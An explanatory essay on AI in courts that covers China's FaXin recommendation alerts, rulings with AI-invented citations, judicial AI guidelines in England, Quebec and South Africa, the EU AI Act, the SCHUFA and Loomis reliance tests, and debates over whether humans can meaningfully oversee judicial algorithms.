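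FaXin, a national language model that the Supreme People's Court introduced in 2024, alerts supervisors whenever a judge's decision differs from its recommendation, according to Ferrari and colleagues, who cite forthcoming work by Ernest Lim and Ilya Akdemir. The system also records the time of every action, and this record feeds into the judge's performance review. In McLaughlin and Spiess's terms, this penalises every departure from the recommendation, including the correct ones. Litigants see only the final judgment, so they cannot tell whether the judge agreed with the recommendation or gave in to it.

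A system that flags unusual sentences could come to accept a narrower range over time without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose it flags any sentence outside the range that covers 90 per cent of similar cases. If judges avoid alerts by moving their sentences towards the middle, the next version will learn from a narrower range and flag sentences that the earlier version accepted. Sentencing would appear more consistent, but some of that consistency would come from judges adjusting to the software. The data on past sentencing is also incomplete, because the public database used for much of this work does not contain every judgment.

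Studies of actual use suggest that such tools may have less influence than official descriptions imply. Shanghai's System 206 helps judges check evidence and is meant to make criminal decisions more uniform. Research by Wanqiang Wu and Xifen Lin, cited by Ferrari and colleagues, found that its benefits were uneven and that courts used it mostly in simple, high-volume cases, where judges may already have agreed. Researchers could test whether alerts change decisions by comparing similar courts that received them at different times. They would also need to read the flagged cases to see whether judges had good reasons for departing from the recommendation. No such study of FaXin appears to have been published.

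### Errors in issued rulings

In 2025, two US federal judges, Henry Wingate in Mississippi and Julien Neals in New Jersey, issued rulings with mistakes that a careful review should have caught. The rulings cited nonexistent cases, contained false quotations, and in places misdescribed what a plaintiff had alleged. Wu reports that the judges blamed a clerk and an intern who had used AI. Lawyers in the cases spotted the mistakes, and the judges hastily corrected them. Neals then banned generative AI for research and drafting in his chambers.

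In both cases a person stood between the software and the judge, which may have weakened the review. A judge who knows that software wrote a draft may look up every citation, but if she thinks her clerk wrote it, she may assume the clerk has already checked them. The lawyers had an advantage over both because they knew what they had and hadn't alleged.

Parties can also introduce AI errors. Ferrari and colleagues cite a 2025 Georgia appeal, *Shahid v. Esaam*, in which a trial court used an order that relied on nonexistent cases. A court that bans AI in its own chambers therefore still has to check what lawyers submit.

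Legal research tools have reduced the problem but not removed it. Wu mentions a 2024 Stanford study in which AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters made mistakes in 17 to 33 per cent of queries. Both companies say their tools have improved a great deal since then, which is very likely given how far language models have advanced. But better tools will not necessarily make people better reviewers, because a judge who has checked 200 citations without finding a mistake may stop checking.

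The known incidents don't show how often review fails, because nobody knows how many rulings were written with AI's help. They also over-represent mistakes that are easy to prove. Anyone can search for a case and find that it doesn't exist, but it is harder to show that a draft gives too little weight to a witness. Litigants also differ in their ability to find mistakes. Lawyers caught the errors in Mississippi and New Jersey, but a tenant without a lawyer might not know to check a citation.

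Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court recently set aside an arbitration award because of overreliance on AI. The article raises the questions of how much reliance is too much and how anyone could detect it when there are no invented sources. The finished award would rarely show overreliance. A court would learn more from the AI's original draft, the arbitrator's edits and a record of which documents the arbitrator opened before signing.

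## Rules and arguments on who must decide

Courts rarely try to define how much reliance on a machine is too much. Most of their rules require a human to decide and describe the help a judge may accept, but these descriptions vary widely. Two older rulings about scores, one from the EU's highest court and one from Wisconsin, come closer to a test of reliance. The rules also leave open why a person should decide, and legal scholars disagree about that.

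### Three ways to draw the line

In England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, allows AI "to support but not replace judicial decision-making". According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), AI must not determine the outcome of a case or displace the judge's reasoning, analysis or discretion, and judges must review, verify and approve any output they use. Whether AI has supported or replaced a judge's decision-making depends on its effect on the judge. Often only she can know what that effect was, and the experiments on anchoring suggest that even she may be wrong about it.

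Quebec's courts instead distinguish between tasks. Their *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec, 31 August 2026) advise judges not to use generative AI for legal reasoning, analysing facts, assessing evidence or credibility, determining the outcome or drafting the reasons. A judge may use it to build a chronology from facts she has already identified, to summarise a document descriptively, or to find information within a specified document. The guidelines date from a few months after a newspaper reported that a Quebec ruling cited nonexistent cases.

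A judge may also use generative AI to correct or translate her own writing. The French text excludes draft judgments, so she could have AI polish a speech but not a ruling. News reports such as CFJC Today's *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026) mention the permission but leave out this exception.

The guidelines are recommendations, but the chief justices who signed them sound stricter in the press release, Tribunaux judiciaires du Québec's *Utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026). They say that generative AI cannot do any part of the work of judging.

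Quebec's line is clearer than England's, but it is hard to apply to summaries. The guidelines allow AI to restate who said what and in what order, but only the judge may decide what is relevant, decisive or credible. A two-page summary of 200 pages of testimony must omit about 99 per cent of the text, and it is difficult to see how software could choose what to omit without some test of relevance.

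In *FJL v TGO* (2026), Judge Opperman of the High Court of South Africa distinguished AI as an assistant from AI as "a decision-maker or verifier of last instance". An assistant may summarise, research, edit and help with drafting, provided the judge checks the output. The case began as a dispute over school fees, in which an acting judge ruled against a divorced father who wanted to move his two children to a cheaper school. When he appealed, the two sides agreed on a list of 11 discrepancies in one of the acting judge's rulings, including a reference to a case that does not exist. Opperman would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his case if she had been able to conclude that the true decision-maker was a machine.

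Lawyers have quoted this distinction widely, but it has limited legal weight. Opperman wrote separately and made no finding that the acting judge had used AI. The two judges in the majority declined to discuss the subject. Mawson (2026) reports in *AI takes the bench before the rulebook is ready* that the country's judges are also drafting a national policy, which was still unfinished in October.

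The table shows how the three approaches would probably treat some common uses.

| Use of AI | England and Wales | Quebec | Opperman's distinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise testimony without comment | Yes, if the judge checks it | Yes, under strict conditions | Yes, if the judge checks it |
| Polish the language of a draft judgment | Yes, if the judge checks it | No | Yes, if the judge checks it |
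| Reconcile disputed payments | Probably | No | Probably |
| Write up reasons after the judge has decided | Unclear | No | Probably |
| Determine the outcome | No | No | No |

The third row is a real case from August 2026, in which a South African court had to decide whether a bank could repossess a Mercedes. The buyer said the bank had ignored some of his payments. The judge asked ChatGPT to reconcile his records with the bank's, disclosed this in the ruling and said she had checked the result. This looks like assistance because anyone can redo the arithmetic, but the parties also disputed whether the bank had credited the payments, and Quebec's guidelines keep contested facts away from AI.

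In 2023 Colin Birss, now England's senior judge for AI, used ChatGPT to summarise an area of law for a judgment. This too would have breached Quebec's guidelines. He said he already knew the answer and could recognise an acceptable one. That is a good safeguard, but it works only for judges who already know the answer.

### After a breach

Courts also disagree about what should happen to a ruling that contains AI errors. Opperman quotes a July 2026 decision by India's Supreme Court that a ruling based on invented precedents is no decision at all, even if they did not affect the result. In South Africa, both sides accepted that the acting judge's order was valid, and all three appeal judges upheld it because they thought it was right. The Indian rule deters carelessness better, but it can force a litigant with a good case to start again because of a judge's mistake.

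In April 2026, Quebec's Superior Court annulled an arbitrator's award in which all the cited authorities appeared to be invented by AI, according to *The Tribune*'s opinion piece *AI’s use in legal decisions poses major risks*. The judge ruled that an arbitrator cannot delegate his decision to anyone else, let alone a language model.

These rules depend on someone discovering the breach. *The right to a human judge*, an article by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, points out that the errors in *FJL v TGO* came to light only because the father's lawyers checked the citations. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) notes that Quebec's judges have no duty to disclose that they used AI. A judge there who asks a chatbot who should win, and then cites only real cases, would probably never be found out.

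Some rules also rest on claims about what AI can do, which could make them short-lived. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI* quotes earlier guidelines from the Supreme Court of Victoria, in Australia, saying that the court does not use AI for decisions because AI "does not engage in a reasoning process". Readers who have seen models prove famous mathematical conjectures may doubt this. Under the court's newer guidelines, AI remains an aid, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued by Australia's Supreme Court of Victoria*. Quebec's guidelines make similar claims about understanding, but they also rely on the fact that nobody can hold a model to account, which would remain true even if models improved.

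### Judicial AI under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates the tool as well as the judge. Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is meant to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. High-risk systems are legal, but their makers must meet requirements, including on data quality, documentation and accuracy. A recital, which guides interpretation but is not binding by itself, adds that the final decision must remain a human activity.

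The Act exempts some tools from its high-risk rules if they do not materially influence decisions, including tools that only improve work a person has already completed. Software that polishes a finished judgment might therefore be exempt, but an AI research assistant would not. Systems that profile people are never exempt, so an AI system that scores defendants would not qualify. Quebec's guidelines treat polishing and research in nearly the opposite way, since they forbid using AI to polish a draft judgment but allow some searches.

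Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design a high-risk system so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. The design must also enable that person to remain aware of automation bias. A court using such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Judges have the authority, but many have had little training of this kind.

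The original text would have applied these duties from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone the duties for systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. On that timetable, European courts do not yet have to comply with them.

The Act also gives people affected by a decision a right to an explanation of the part AI played in it. Metikoš and van Domselaar note that, unlike the similar right in the EU's data protection law, this right covers systems that merely assist a judge. It could help a litigant more than the oversight duty does, but she first has to know that AI was used.

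### When a score is already the decision

European data protection law restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it seems not to cover any system that includes a judge. South African law uses the same word, and The Legal Quorum argues that a trivial human review is enough to avoid the restriction there.

The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this gap in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced a number and the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, applicants would lack protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which knew how it was calculated, had not refused the loan.

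The SCHUFA ruling did not concern judges, and criminal courts come under a separate EU directive with a similar restriction. But the ruling's reasoning would fit a judge who receives a score she cannot explain. Metikoš and van Domselaar conclude that the data protection right to an explanation would apply only to "robot judges". If courts extended the SCHUFA reasoning to judges, some human judges might count as "robot judges" under that right.

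In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered the case of Eric Loomis, who had pleaded guilty to two charges linked to a drive-by shooting. The judge sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing a report that rated him a high risk, based on COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps its method secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a calculation he was not allowed to examine.

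The court upheld Loomis's sentence. It allowed judges to consider such scores, but not to use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score also may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence, and the report must carry written warnings about the tool's limits. Loomis's sentencing judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

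### A judge who agrees 97 times in 100

Suppose a judge receives 100 bail recommendations, 85 for release and 15 for detention, and confirms 97 of them. This is roughly the rate reported for Catalan prison officials and much higher than the rate researchers have found among American judges.

Lind follows the tool in 97 per cent of cases, which seems to meet the SCHUFA test of drawing strongly on the machine. In that German case, the bank refused almost everyone with a poor score, so the closer comparison is how often Lind follows recommendations to detain. Her overall rate does not show this. If her three overrides all release people the tool would detain, she follows 12 of its 15 recommendations to detain, or 80 per cent. If all three detain people the tool would release, she follows all 15.

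She might also have made most of the same orders without the tool. To find out, the court could withhold the recommendation in a random half of 400 hearings and compare her orders in that half with what the tool would have advised. If she agreed with the unseen advice 95 per cent of the time, the tool would have changed about two orders in every 100; if 70 per cent, about 27, give or take seven. The court in Luxembourg did not say how much influence is too much, but 27 in 100 is surely closer to the bank's situation than two.

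Lind would find the Loomis test much easier to pass. It applies to one sentence at a time, so no appeal court would see the 97 per cent. In each case she could write that she had also considered the charge, the criminal record and a missed court date. The tool has probably counted all three already, so she would be repeating the score in words, even though the factors sound independent. The test would have more force if judges had to either name a factor that the tool leaves out, such as a new job, or state that they had nothing to add to the score.

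Neither test measures whether Lind's decisions are good. If the tool's advice is right in 97 per cent of cases and she overrides it in only the other 3 per cent, all her decisions are correct. She might still fail the SCHUFA test because she follows the tool so often, while a judge who overrides it at random would look far more independent.

Webber Wentzel's article offers a version of Opperman's test in which a machine has made the judgment if the judge relies so heavily on its output that the real consideration of the case happened outside her mind. This test would identify the right judges if it could be applied, but an appeal court cannot observe where that consideration happened. It could look at whether she recorded a view first, how long she had the file open and what she changed, but courts do not normally give litigants such records.

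### Reasons written after the outcome

Judges in most legal systems have to give reasons. The reasons show the losing side why it lost and allow a higher court to check the decision. They also curb arbitrary decisions, as South Africa's Constitutional Court noted in a passage Opperman quotes. In Europe the duty to give reasons is part of the right to a fair trial, but Metikoš and van Domselaar know of no case that settles what the duty requires when a judge uses AI.

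Suppose Judge Lind decides to dismiss a claim because it was filed too late. She tells a language model the result, and it drafts a judgment that gives two grounds, lateness and weak evidence. She reads the draft, agrees with it and signs. The claimant appeals and shows that the claim was filed on time. The appeal court may still uphold the dismissal because of the weak evidence, a ground that the model supplied and Lind had not considered when she made her decision.

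If the model had only expanded on lateness, its text would have been a fair account of her decision, and the claimant would have won the appeal. Machine-written reasons can therefore serve the first two purposes of the duty, provided they contain the judge's actual grounds and no others. They do little to serve the third, because the model will produce text even when the judge would have got stuck.

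Canadian law already has a test for judgments whose reasons are copied from someone else. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, a trial judge had copied large parts of his ruling almost word for word from one side's written argument. The Supreme Court of Canada held that copying does not by itself invalidate a judgment. The losing party must show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not consider the issues and decide them independently.

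Lee, a Canadian lawyer, believes that a judgment written with AI's help would probably fail this test. That seems too strong, because courts presume that judges have done their job, and a judge who decided alone and then used AI to write would have a good defence. In Lee's favour, though, nobody has had a chance to answer what the model wrote, whereas when a judge copies from one party, the other has already had the chance to answer the argument.

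Singapore's chief justice, Sundaresh Menon, would restrict AI even more in writing a judge's reasons than in suggesting outcomes. The Supreme Court of Singapore's *Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon Highlights the Importance of Human Judgment* (2026) summarises a speech in which he found the case for AI strongest when it gathers information, weaker when it analyses material or proposes outcomes, and weakest when it formulates a judge's reasons. This conflicts with the practice of judges who decide first and then have AI write the reasons. They can reply that clerks have long drafted reasons for judges, but a clerk can tell the judge when a decision can't be justified in writing.

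### Judges who could be judged

All these rules assume that a human should decide. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson give the most developed argument for this that does not depend on machines being inaccurate. They argue that in a democracy the people who judge should themselves be open to judgment. A judge who sends someone to prison could in principle be tried herself, and she knows what it would mean to lose years of her life, whereas a machine has no life to lose. On this view a trial is partly an encounter between equals, which a machine cannot provide however accurate it is.

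The argument also explains what is wrong with a judge who signs whatever the system recommends. She could be a defendant one day, but that vulnerability cannot affect the decision if she has not really judged the case. This is a stricter standard than most of the guidelines set. Victoria Sharp, one of England's most senior judges, has a similar worry. In The Justice Gap's *Senior judge warns of dangers of ‘gradual drift’ towards AI justice*, she describes courts moving from standardised prompts and summaries to standardised risk scores and eventually standardised outcomes, while still appearing independent.

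The main objection is that the roles are often not reversible in practice. A judge with a secure salary is unlikely to face eviction, and a judge who is a citizen cannot be deported. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can answer that the equality lies in each person's standing under the law, not in how likely a judge is to face such a case. But a legislature could then claim much the same equality for a machine that decided everyone's cases, including those of the legislators who approved it.

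Waiting for a human judge can also harm claimants where courts have long backlogs, as in Pakistan. If a machine could decide a wage claim correctly this week and a human judge could reach it in three years, the claimant would have to wait those three years to be judged by an equal. It seems reasonable to let her decide whether that is worth the delay.

### Reasons that persuade, and an appeal to a human

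Eugene Volokh took the opposite position in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019), written before any model could do a judge's job. He proposed a competition in which expert evaluators compare opinions by a machine and by human judges without knowing which is which. If they find the machine's opinions at least as persuasive as those of ordinary competent judges, and the system is secure against tampering, he would in principle accept it as a judge.

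His best point is that we already assess human judges by what they write. Nobody can observe a judge's thinking directly, so the public has to rely mostly on whether the written opinion convinces informed readers. A machine might also apply the law more reliably than judges do, as GPT-5 did in Posner and Saran's test.

A model trained to write convincingly may become better at defending wrong rulings as well as right ones, and the evaluators would have to read the whole case file to notice a missing witness. Critics also argue that a text can look like legal reasoning without anyone having followed a rule to produce it. That objection is weaker if the rulings are reliably right, but the competition as described would not show whether they are.

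An appeal to a human would catch some mistakes. *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary* (Vos, 2026) considers this and other safeguards. Geoffrey Vos, then the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, expects machines to decide some cases and sees no objection in principle when competent commercial parties agree to it. He cites eBay as an example of people already accepting such decisions elsewhere. It handles 60 million disputes a year, reportedly 90 per cent of them without human intervention. He suggests that courts might start with fairly mechanical questions, such as compensation for an injury or the value of shares.

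Vos would not allow AI to decide cases without consent. The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees an "independent and impartial tribunal", and he thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that others disagree. In an earlier speech (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), he accepted that a government might use AI to set someone's pension, but described a final judicial decision as that person's last chance to challenge it. He wants people to understand what they are losing, and the legislature to debate the issue properly and change the law, before they give up a human decision.

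Consent protects litigants less when the alternative is a long wait for a human judge. Vos himself imagines litigants choosing between a nearly free decision in minutes and a human one in months or years. A large company can wait, but a tenant who needs her deposit back may feel she has no choice. The right to appeal to a human is also a limited safeguard. If parties appealed as rarely as they do in Pakistan's district courts, a human would review only about one case in 50, and would see the machine's reasons before forming a view. A right to a fresh hearing, in which the human judge decided before seeing the machine's ruling, would protect litigants better but save less time.

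### Letting the mix vary

A middle position is that the division of work should depend on the circumstances. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC), which supports American state courts, takes this approach. Its *Principles and Practices for AI in State Courts* (2025) requires a human to take part in any high-risk use, but only to monitor the process when the risk is minimal. NCSC guidance rates legal research on a reliable platform as moderate risk, because checking usually reveals the errors. It rates legal analysis as high risk if it could affect someone's rights or the outcome of a case. The EU's AI Act classifies both the research and the analysis as high risk.

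Whether a human or a machine decides a case should depend on how far the rules settle it, as well as on the stakes. Machines have done best in cases the rules largely settle, and human discretion adds least there. A machine is well suited to calculating a late-payment penalty from a fixed table, but not to deciding which parent a child should live with, because the law gives the judge a standard and leaves the rest to her judgement.

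Many cases are harder to classify. A strict deadline may settle an asylum appeal as firmly as a parking fine, although the asylum seeker risks persecution and the driver only a small payment. The stakes can also differ between the parties, as when a landlord regards $800 as trivial but the tenant needs it for food. If courts let machines decide every claim under $1,000, the machines would mostly be deciding the disputes of people with little money.

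Somebody also has to sort the cases, and this can require the same judgement that the system is meant to save. A claim may look like simple arithmetic until the defendant mentions that she was in hospital when the bill arrived. If the sorting software treats this as irrelevant, no human will consider whether it should excuse her. Courts could reduce this danger by letting either party move a case to a human judge without giving a reason or paying a fee. That would also make consent more genuine, as long as the wait for a human judge was not too long.

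### Whether people can do the overseeing

Ben Green, who ran the bail experiments with Chen, disputes the assumption behind nearly all these rules that people can supervise algorithms effectively. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that rely on such supervision and argues that people are mostly unable to provide it. He argues that the policies can therefore do harm, by making it easier for governments to adopt faulty tools on the assumption that a human will catch the errors, and by shifting blame from those who chose the tool to the person using it.

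The experiments described earlier mostly support him about catching errors, and his point about blame fits the courts' rules. Quebec's guidelines state that no mistake can be attributed to the tool, and the English statement keeps the judge fully accountable. Accountability gives a judge a reason to check, but not the time or ability to do so. Vos dismisses complaints about invented citations because, he says, lawyers who fail to check deserve their punishment. Later in the same lecture, though, he admits that machines will produce advice much faster than judges can check it, and he wonders how carefully judges will check once they trust the software.

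Quebec's optional checklist is more demanding than a general duty to review. It includes questions on whether the judge formed and recorded her own analysis before consulting the tool (judge-first order), and whether she can reject any suggestion without justifying herself. By contrast, China's FaXin and Kentucky's bail law placed a burden on judges who departed from the tool's suggestions. Although the checklist is not binding and the evidence for judge-first order is mixed, it at least addresses the mistakes people make when using such tools.

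Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public could then review the agency's case. England's plan for testing and a central steering group partly meets these requirements, but "robust testing" of the software would not be enough, because the court would also have to test whether judges can oversee it as proposed.

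Almost no court could meet this standard today, because hardly anyone has tested sitting judges in this way. Applied strictly, it would block useful tools as well as dangerous ones. Critics could also object that courts have never had to prove that judges can catch their clerks' mistakes. But a court could run a simple test by planting known errors in draft rulings for closed cases and counting how many its judges find. If the software gets five drafts in 100 wrong and judges catch two of those, three wrong rulings will get through. For comparison, the court would also need to know how many rulings in 100 it gets wrong without the software, which few courts now know.
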